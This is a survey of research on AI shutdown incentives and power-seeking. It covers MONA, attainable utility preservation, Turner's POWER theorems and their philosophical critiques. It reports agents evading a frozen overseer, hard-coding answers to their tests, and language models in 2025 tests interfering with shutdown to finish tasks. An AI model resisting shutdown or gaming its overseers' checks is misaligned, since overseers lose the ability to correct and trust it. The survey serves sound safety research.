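In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent learned to hide nationality in the summary in a way that swayed the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, not from observed results, for much the same reason that a path-specific objective must use an estimate of Z that the agent's action cannot affect.

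BoMAI, the boxed agent of 2019, also relied on a short horizon. MONA adds approval, which allows longer plans, but only ones the overseer can follow. The researchers expected this to rule out good but surprising strategies along with harmful ones, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. None of the three settings includes a shutdown button. The theorem implies that training gives the agent no reason to prevent a shutdown at a later step, unless the overseer approves of actions that happen to prevent it.

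The overseer's forecast in the camera grid came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a forecast learned from examples. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time after MONA training. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and reported mostly single runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

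## Theorems on power-seeking by optimal policies, 2019–2021

Indifference methods and path-specific objectives matter only if an ordinary agent would otherwise have a reason to resist shutdown. Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives an agent such a reason. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will share certain intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to prove one mathematical conjecture. In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, disagreed, writing that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

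The thesis concerns most goals, so proving it requires a way to count goals and a definition of what is useful for achieving most of them.

### Resources in a toy universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made an early attempt at this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which MIRI announced in November 2015. Their universe consists of separate regions. The agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources, which determine the actions it can take next. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions. They examine whether the agent will leave a region alone when it is indifferent to that region, meaning that the region's state never affects the sum.

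In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and does not care about a region where people live, which starts as 1010. Using only its own bits, it can burn two and flip the other two, ending with two 1s. Its best strategy is to burn all four bits in the people's region, which gives it enough energy to flip all of its own and end with four.

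Under the general theorem, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region the agent ignores if two conditions hold. Some plan in that region must give back at least the resources it uses, as solar panels do when they generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. The extra resources must also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. The conclusion still holds if the agent cares about the region somewhat, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. In the example the gain is 2, so an agent that valued an untouched region at 1.5 would still take from it. The model also allows the agent to trade with people, but it does so only while trade gets it more than taking by force.

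Benson-Tilsen and Soares granted that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. The model assumes that resources exist and make new actions possible, which is close to what the thesis is supposed to explain. Shutdown is also awkward to represent because the agent stands outside the model's universe, so a modeller has to add a rule that the agent loses all its actions when some region enters a certain state.

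### A penalty on changing what the agent could do

Turner came to the subject from the problem of side effects. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described starting from a partial goal, such as crossing a room, that does not mention the things an agent might break on the way. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a remedy called attainable utility preservation, in which the agent pursues its main reward R but is penalized for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

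The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, under which it could earn 8 and 12 after doing nothing, but 2 and 10 after breaking a machine. The total change is 6 + 2 = 8 out of 20, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.27. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers care about. On small grids, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

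One of the test grids has an off switch. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, and the agent can reach its goal, worth 1, only by disabling it. The best result is therefore an agent that lets itself be shut down and never reaches the goal. The full method achieved this, and two weaker versions failed for instructive reasons:

- *Penalising only losses.* An agent that stays on can achieve more than one that is off, so this version imposed no penalty for disabling the switch. The full method penalises gains in ability as well.
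- *Looking one step ahead.* An agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting and disabling look almost equally good. For an auxiliary goal that rewards simply being on, the penalty is only 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250. The full method simulates nine steps, by which time one branch has the agent running and the other has it switched off.

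The one-step version avoided interfering with the off-switch only when λ was above 1. At those values, the agent never completes a task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and removes all its other abilities.

The penalty discourages the agent from preventing or causing shutdown, as the 2015 conditions require. Unlike the Berkeley robots, the agent needs no correct model of what people want. But it accepts shutdown because that is what happens if it does nothing. The test does not cover a stop order that the agent must carry out itself, and the successful agent had a perfect model of a tiny world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the penalty by replacing the attainable rewards with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

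### POWER as average attainable reward

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the theorems about power as a product of this work on side effects. The penalty records how well an agent could pursue each of many goals. Averaging over all the goals gives a single number for how much the agent could achieve from a given state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, named this number POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

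$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here R is a randomly chosen reward function and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns from state s. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The later rewards have a combined weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front converts their total into an average reward per step.

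Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a shutdown state the agent gets the same reward forever and has no choices, so the state's POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. At a crossroads with two exits, each leading to a state where the agent stays forever, an optimal agent takes the better exit. The better of two draws is below x with probability x², so its average, and therefore the crossroads' POWER, is 2/3. With n exits of this kind, POWER is n/(n + 1). The shutdown state's reward is random here, whereas the off state of the cleaning robot in the earlier example always gave 0.

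Delay reduces POWER. If the agent must spend one step in a corridor before reaching the crossroads, its POWER in the corridor at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65.

An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's LessWrong post explaining the theory, gives the example of a clown who seeks POWER by stealing millions from a crime syndicate, then throws it away by burning the money. The comparison also depends on the discount factor γ. If one roommate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has more POWER when γ is near 0 and the second when γ is near 1.

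The definition of POWER does not imply that optimal policies seek it. An agent that waited at the crossroads forever to keep its options open would usually do worse than one that took an exit. In a counterexample in the appendix to the published paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. The researchers therefore had to find conditions under which optimal policies do tend to seek POWER.

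### Counting reward functions

Some reward functions favour shutdown, so no theorem could show that every optimal policy avoids it. The published version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), makes a claim about most reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by reassigning its values to the states in every possible way. By the paper's definition, most reward functions favour action a over action a′ if, in every orbit, at least as many functions make a strictly better than a′ as make it strictly worse.

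Suppose a garden robot in its shed receives a stop order. It can obey and enter the off state for good, or slip out into the yard and from there settle for good in the greenhouse or the orchard. It maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so only the state where it ends up matters. If the three end states have the rewards 5, 3 and 1 in some order, there are six arrangements:

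| Off | Greenhouse | Orchard | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Greenhouse |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Greenhouse |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Orchard |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Orchard |

The robot accepts shutdown in two arrangements and evades it in four. The shed and the yard also have rewards, so the full orbit of a function with five different values has 120 members. The robot passes through those two states only briefly, so their rewards do not affect its average reward, and shutdown is best in 40 of the 120 members.

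The definition is demanding because it must hold in every orbit. If it required only that half of all reward functions favour evasion, the other half might form a recognisable group from which designers could safely choose. On the website turntrout, Turner compared this to the game Minesweeper. A player who knows only that half of the squares hide mines can hope that all the mines are on one side. That hope fails if, for every square, either the square or its mirror image hides a mine. The same counting applies to a person's beliefs about the goal. For any probability distribution over reward functions, at least half of its rearranged versions make evasion at least as likely to be optimal as obedience.

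### Why the larger set of futures wins

The proof pairs reward functions, so it does not need to list them. In any arrangement where shutdown is the best end state, swapping the rewards of the off state and the greenhouse gives the greenhouse the highest reward, so the robot goes out. Two different arrangements are still different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours going out. At most half of the orbit can therefore favour shutdown. Swapping the off state with the orchard gives each arrangement that favours shutdown a second partner, which is why the share that favours going out is two thirds in the table.

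To extend this to any finite MDP, Turner and colleagues represent each policy by a list of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.5, if a robot goes from the shed through the yard to the greenhouse and stays there, its list is 1 for the shed, 0.5 for the yard and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 for the greenhouse. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. An action that leaves more options open gives the agent more lists to choose from.

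Now suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every list available after action a′ into a list available after action a. The futures that follow a then contain a copy of the futures that follow a′. If a reward function makes a′ the better action, applying the same swap to its rewards makes a worth at least what a′ was worth before, because a offers that copy with the same rewards. The swap also makes a′ worth at most what a was worth before. So a becomes the better action, and every reward function that favours a′ again has a partner that favours a. The comparison can leave out lists that are never strictly the best for any reward function.

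When such a copy exists, the result holds for every discount factor, and action a also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards. The garden robot's choice doesn't meet the condition, because obeying takes the robot to its end state in one step and going out takes two, and swapping states cannot change that. With γ near 0 and uniformly random rewards, the robot in effect compares the off state with the yard, and each is better for half of the reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions that favour going out rises to two thirds.

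Between these extremes, most reward functions can even favour the option that leaves the agent fewer choices. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an environment where an agent can enter a dead end at once or take a path that keeps a further choice open. With rewards skewed towards the top of the range and a suitable discount factor, the dead end is optimal for about 91% of reward functions. The longer path averages several draws, and that average is rarely as high as a single lucky draw.

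### Shutdown under average reward

For an agent that maximises average reward, only the state or cycle of states where it settles matters. The alternatives to shutdown then need to include a copy of the shutdown option only among those final cycles, which is a much easier condition to meet. Shutdown is a cycle of one state with no way out. An agent that avoids it can still settle in any of the other cycles, and one other single-state cycle is enough to swap with shutdown. With more such cycles, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown falls. In a grid adapted from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, the agent can settle in any of eleven states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, optimal policies avoid any given one of these states for 10/11 of reward functions.

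The same reasoning applies to games if one keeps the rules and assigns the rewards at random. In one tic-tac-toe position against a fixed opponent, five moves end the game immediately and a sixth keeps five other outcomes possible. The sixth move is optimal for half of the reward functions, and each of the other five is optimal for a tenth.

Under average reward, the effort of preventing shutdown makes no difference, because even a thousand steps spent disabling a button don't affect a robot's average over an endless future. With discounting, by contrast, the cleaning robot left its button alone when γ was low enough.

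The theorem about final cycles is about where an agent tends not to stay, and the agent may still pass through those states. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will probably not stay on that exact spot forever, but it may well cross it. An agent that enters the off state stays there, so an agent that tends not to stay off also tends not to enter the off state at all.

The tendency of optimal policies to avoid shutdown depends heavily on representing shutdown as a single state. Suppose a model distinguished being off in the shed from being off beside it, and an obedient robot could choose between them. Obeying and going out would then each lead to two end states, and each would be optimal under 12 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. With a third way of being off, most assignments would favour shutdown. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental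 in MDPs*, Turner assumed a single shutdown state and argued that, under this assumption, no reasonable model of the environment would have most agents accept deactivation.

Designers also do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers, and they might favour simple ones. Turner addressed this objection with another theorem, explained on turntrout. If a short program computes a reward function that favours shutdown, a slightly longer program can compute the same function and then swap the states. Under a prior that halves a function's weight for every extra bit of program length, as AIXI's prior does for environments, the swapped function has at least a fixed fraction of the original's weight. But if the swap takes 20 bits to describe, the guaranteed fraction is only about a millionth. Turner thought the true fraction was much larger, since many different swaps would work, but did not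 prove it. The theorem shows that simplicity alone does not eliminate goals that favour evasion. It does not establish whether such goals are common among simple ones.

### From the preprint to the published paper

The early preprint had narrower proofs but made broader claims. It stated that little of interest could be proved without assuming that every state's reward comes from the same distribution, because a specially chosen distribution could favour any part of the environment. Turner spent half a year looking for a way around this, then found it in the old proof. The swap of states used to prove the case of identical distributions also pairs up individual reward functions.

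| | Preprint | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finite, and each action has one certain result | Finite, and results may be random |
| Rewards | Independent draws from the same distribution for every state | Any reward function, compared with its rearrangements |
| Discounting | Mainly the limit as γ approaches 1 | Some results for every γ, others for average reward |
| Shutdown | Avoiding it is favoured in any MDP that represents a real task and has a shutdown state | Optimal policies tend to avoid it if the environment has certain symmetries |

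The preprint also stated that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Its authors believed, "slightly extrapolating" from the results, that the agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The published conclusion is more careful, saying that seeking control will often involve resisting shutdown "and perhaps monopolizing resources".

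### What the theorems leave unproved

Both versions state that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems cover finite MDPs in which the agent sees the complete state, but in many real tasks the agent sees only part of it. They also cover only optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal.

POWER is also defined in terms of optimal policies, which can make it differ from the ordinary meaning of power. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that they have the power to win the lottery. The appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* suggests replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Its example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find among an astronomical number of actions. With uniformly random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises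 to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Under this measure, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

In this work, the claim that power-seeking harms people is a conjecture. Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* lists as open questions whether seeking POWER is bad for other agents in the environment and whether designers could easily discourage it. Keeping options open can be harmless, or even what people want. For example, by the same counting argument, most reward functions favour steering around a vase, because breaking it removes possible futures. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled the conflict with people directly, through the region whose bits the agent burns, but only by assuming resources. Turner agreed with a review by johnswentworth, which pointed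 out that a state in an MDP describes the whole world, making it hard to talk about resources or about several agents competing for them.

Turner wrote in the dissertation that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with people's. The theorems count reward functions, so they support this prediction only if the agent's actual goal is like a typical member of its orbit. A designer who wants the garden robot to obey can pick one of the two arrangements in which it does. The published paper acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argued that functions without harmful incentives may still be hard to find. This is plausible for open-ended tasks, but it is a claim about designers that the theorems do not address.

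Philosophers have since examined how much the theorems can predict. Tarsney (2025) concluded in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains some truth but may have little predictive value. Thorstad is more critical in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the LessWrong post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. By then, Turner and Tadepalli had extended the counting argument from optimal policies to any retargetable decision procedure.

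## From optimal policies to trained agents: extension and criticism, from 2022

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument of 2021 requires that swapping the rewards of two outcomes can change which one the agent brings about. An agent can meet this condition without making good choices, even if it is clumsy, random or perverse.

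### Decisions that a parameter can redirect

Their example is a position in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the game can end only in these three ways, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple |
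| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death |

An agent that always picks the best outcome survives in four of the six cases, as does one that always picks the worst. An agent that picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. But an agent that always turns left dies whatever its utilities are.

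Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed way of shuffling its parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure ends in A when its parameter is θ, and φ for the shuffle. The condition is:

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

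The parameter is often a reward function, but it can be anything whose entries can be shuffled. If n shuffles each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man one can swap death with the cherry or the apple, so n is 2, which matches the four cases against two.

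### A hard game, analysed on paper

They then applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Without training any agents, they asked whether training would tend to produce one that leaves the first room. After 1,000 steps, an agent can reach far more screens outside that room than inside it. Under most reward functions, an agent that steers towards the final screen with the highest reward therefore leaves the room.

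Suppose an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge is rewarded according to which items it holds at the end. DQN, a deep version of Q-learning from 2015, never learns to leave the first room whatever the reward, so it is not retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. It would then stay in the first room only if the key there were worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would send it out. Turner and Tadepalli expected better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, because a useful training method is one that people can apply to many tasks. On their account, the agents of 2022 could not learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, which is why they did not resist it.

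The result depends heavily on whether the parameter assigns rewards to final outcomes or to actions. Suppose that at the start of the game the agent dies unless it climbs down the ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If the rewards belong to outcomes, the agent climbs down and lives under most arrangements of the rewards. If they belong to actions, climbing down has the highest reward in only a fifth of the arrangements, so the agent usually dies. Turner and Tadepalli regarded goals about actions as less worrying but also less useful. This gap matters for shutdown, because counting outcomes does not cover an agent that values the act of complying with a stop order.

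### Goals that fit the training

A count over all reward functions leaves out the effect of training, which selects among them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that training could have produced. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

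A trained agent may face a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so shuffling those rewards gives a goal that still fits the training. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutdown was the best choice, its reward must have been higher than that of any of these states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these states lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it continues.

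With n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so four places give at least 80%. A place counts if the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted, is more than 1. For example, a place ten steps away where the agent can stay forever counts at a discount factor of 0.83 but not at 0.8.

The true share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown can be much higher than this minimum. With one alternative place, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, staying in that place is worth ten times its reward. Shutdown, whose reward is collected once, is better only if that reward is more than ten times as large, which happens 5% of the time. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better for 95% of goals, while the theorem guarantees only half. The share depends on how shutdown is modelled. If the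 agent instead collected the off state's reward at every step, as in the 2021 model, the share would be half.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from those that fit.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

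The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally, but in pursuit of its learned goal rather than the goal the designers rewarded.

The random choice among goals is the hardest assumption to believe. The CoinRun agent learned a simple rule in training and carried it into unfamiliar situations, rather than assigning them arbitrary values. The last assumption also excludes the obvious remedy of having the agent practise shutting down. If the agent has often entered the off state in training, its behaviour there limits what the reward for that state can be, and the swap may produce a goal that no longer fits that behaviour. The ban on negative rewards matters too, as the cases of the cleaning robot and AIXI show.

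### Whether a share of goals is a probability

Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that this person is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options means that more of the possible rearrangements favor crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system that learns values from reasonably good training may reliably end up willing to shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its goal would make it refuse.

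This objection holds against reading n/(n + 1) as the chance that a given AI will resist. The share is a probability only if training chooses goals at random, which Krakovna and Kramar assumed without argument. Turner and Tadepalli's version counts the reward functions designers could choose instead of the goals an agent could have, but designers do not choose at random either. The results still give designers reason not to rely on an arbitrary goal being safe.

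Thorstad's other example is an objection to counting states. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what such an agent would do.

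### A bias or a strong tendency

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), then asked which acts such an agent is more likely to choose than chance would suggest. From a menu of n acts, that means a probability above 1/n. He found three biases:

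- *Towards leaving less to chance.* If one act brings about X, another brings about Y, and a third tosses a coin between them, the coin toss is never better than both of the others.
- *Towards keeping its present desires.* Bostrom had predicted this one.
- *Towards acts that allow more choices later.* The garden robot's preference for the yard, which leads on to two places, is an example.

He found no such bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the three biases "at best weakly support" the prediction of catastrophe. Even the second bias is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal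 do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Gallow's strongest point is that acquiring resources takes time and may fail. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but for these reasons he is unlikely to try to become one. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. The theorems about average reward leave out this time and risk.

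His conclusion about survival is less convincing in the case of shutdown. He allows that a bias towards later choices can coincide with a bias towards survival in particular decisions, and a stop order looks like such a decision, because an agent that is off has no later choices. *The Veto Variable* replies more directly that if a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down before then makes success less likely, whatever the distribution of goals. As the paper concedes, this argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. The argument also applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled.

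### Tarsney's restricted claim

In 2025, Tarsney answered Gallow, and also Thorstad's earlier working paper, by rebuilding the thesis without rewards or Markov decision processes. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. He measures the agent's power at a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about. One position gives more power than another if its set contains every distribution in the other's set and at least one more.

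A set of options that contains a smaller set is at least as good for any goal, and showing this does not require counting states. An agent that stays on can usually produce the same result as its own shutdown by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. An agent whose goal favours shutdown is not a counterexample, since it loses nothing by staying on and doing nothing.

The argument weakens if the agent cares whether it obeyed. Refusing a stop order and then doing nothing is then a different outcome from complying, so the outcomes available to a disobedient agent no longer include those available to an obedient one. Tarsney considered agents with an aversion to seeking power and replied that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely. But this reply again assumes that we know nothing about the agent's preferences, and designers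 would know about an aversion they had successfully trained in.

His version has another limit. He proved that many pairs of options have no ranking by power that holds for every reasonable way of generating goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option a randomly generated agent tends to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common.

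The thesis predicts most where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, because nearly every goal benefits from such power. Even then, the agent's choice depends on what it expects to get without trying. If it gets 1 for taking control and 0 for trying and failing, an agent that expects 0.5 without trying will try if its chance of success is above 0.5, while one that expects 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 0.9. The thesis predicts little in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control.

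Tarsney and Gallow reach more similar conclusions than their titles suggest, since both find a real but limited tendency. They differ on how much a limited tendency matters. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. That is true, but the 50% figure would need a justification, and he did not argue that the goals of real systems are anything like random.

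### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad mainly criticizes the use of the theorems in arguments for existential risk. Those arguments depend on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue power to an extent that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. This is stronger than the claim that power would help with most goals. He points out that he has uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice its other goals for power.

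Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance helps explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to take over, but gives no reason to expect a system to try. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also compatible with any goal. An agent that wants to save whales can do so more easily when it has more options, but this implies nothing about how it would treat people.

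This is a good objection to arguing directly from the theorems to catastrophe, but it matters less for the shutdown problem. An agent can resist correction without planning to take over the world, and a designer wants it to stop when told to even if its goal is only slightly wrong and nobody's survival is at stake.

Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will have badly wrong goals. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do during a long task when no one asks it about the plan.

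### Turner's reservations

In his May 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the probability that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. In their paper, first posted the following month, Turner and Tadepalli were already more careful about reward, warning in a footnote that capable learning algorithms do not necessarily produce agents that try to maximise the reward function.

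Turner then became more critical of his own work. Before the theorems were published, another researcher had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the best possible policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex. Turner disagreed, which he later called a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. His May 2023 note on the LessWrong post concerned a related fault, how the theory describes reward. He also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, and he thought the 2022 paper was better to cite because it has some chance of applying to real training.

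In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he extended the criticism to the field. He wrote that alignment research rests partly on confused ideas, and worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments. The essay mainly criticized a different counting argument, about whether training will produce AIs that deceive their overseers. That argument has much the same form as Krakovna and Kramar's, since both move from the number of goals that fit the training to the goal a trained system probably has. By September 2024 he had become less pessimistic about technical alignment.

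### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in September 2025 that in tests, several leading language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97%.

Researchers disagree about whether this is self-preservation. In July 2025, two researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that the instructions in Palisade's earlier tests were ambiguous, because they told the models to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the two researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced the behaviour, but it persisted in some models.

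Neither explanation would confirm or refute the theorems. If the instructions were unclear, the models were choosing between two orders, and the tests show little about what most goals favour. If the models were protecting themselves, they behaved as the theorems suggest many agents would, but they might have learned this from human writing or from training that rewarded finishing tasks whatever the consequences. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all. A model that always complied would not refute the theorems either, because they allow for a minority of goals that favour shutdown.

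The tests are also far from Krakovna and Kramar's setting, in which the agent faces a situation unlike any in its training. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about machines being switched off, so a stop order resembles situations in their training. A closer test of retargetability would treat the task in the prompt as the parameter. Researchers would give one model many tasks with the same stop order, including some that it could complete only by shutting down, and count how often it complied. If it complied on the tasks that required shutdown and resisted on most others, its behaviour would depend on the goal in the way the theorem requires. If it complied whatever the task, as designers want, it would resemble the Pac-Man that always turns left.

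## How much attention the work drew, and why

Philosophers, forum writers and eventually Turner himself argued over the power-seeking theorems for years. Other results, including some that came closer to a working design, drew almost no response when they appeared.

### Venues and citations

AI researchers usually present their main results at large yearly conferences such as NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI. Half of the twelve papers below appeared at one of those three. Workshops and preprints carry less weight. Holtman's second paper, *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), appeared at a much smaller conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

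| Paper | Where it appeared | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, the five conditions | AAAI workshop, 2015 | 4 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the off-switch game | IJCAI, 2017 | 4 |
| Wängberg and colleagues, the game with other kinds of error | Springer volume, 2017 | 5 |
| Everitt and colleagues, the AGI safety literature review | IJCAI, 2018 | 3 |
| Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, diagrams of safety proposals | IJCAI workshop, 2019 | 4 |
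| Holtman, the car factory and its proof | Preprint, 2019 | 1 |
| Holtman, the version with lighter mathematics | AGI conference, 2020 | 1 |
| Everitt and colleagues, the four incentive concepts | AAAI, 2021 | 5 |
| Langlois and Everitt, modified actions | AAAI, 2021 | 2 |
| *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* | Journal, 2021 | 4 |
| Turner and colleagues, optimal policies | NeurIPS, 2021 | 5 |
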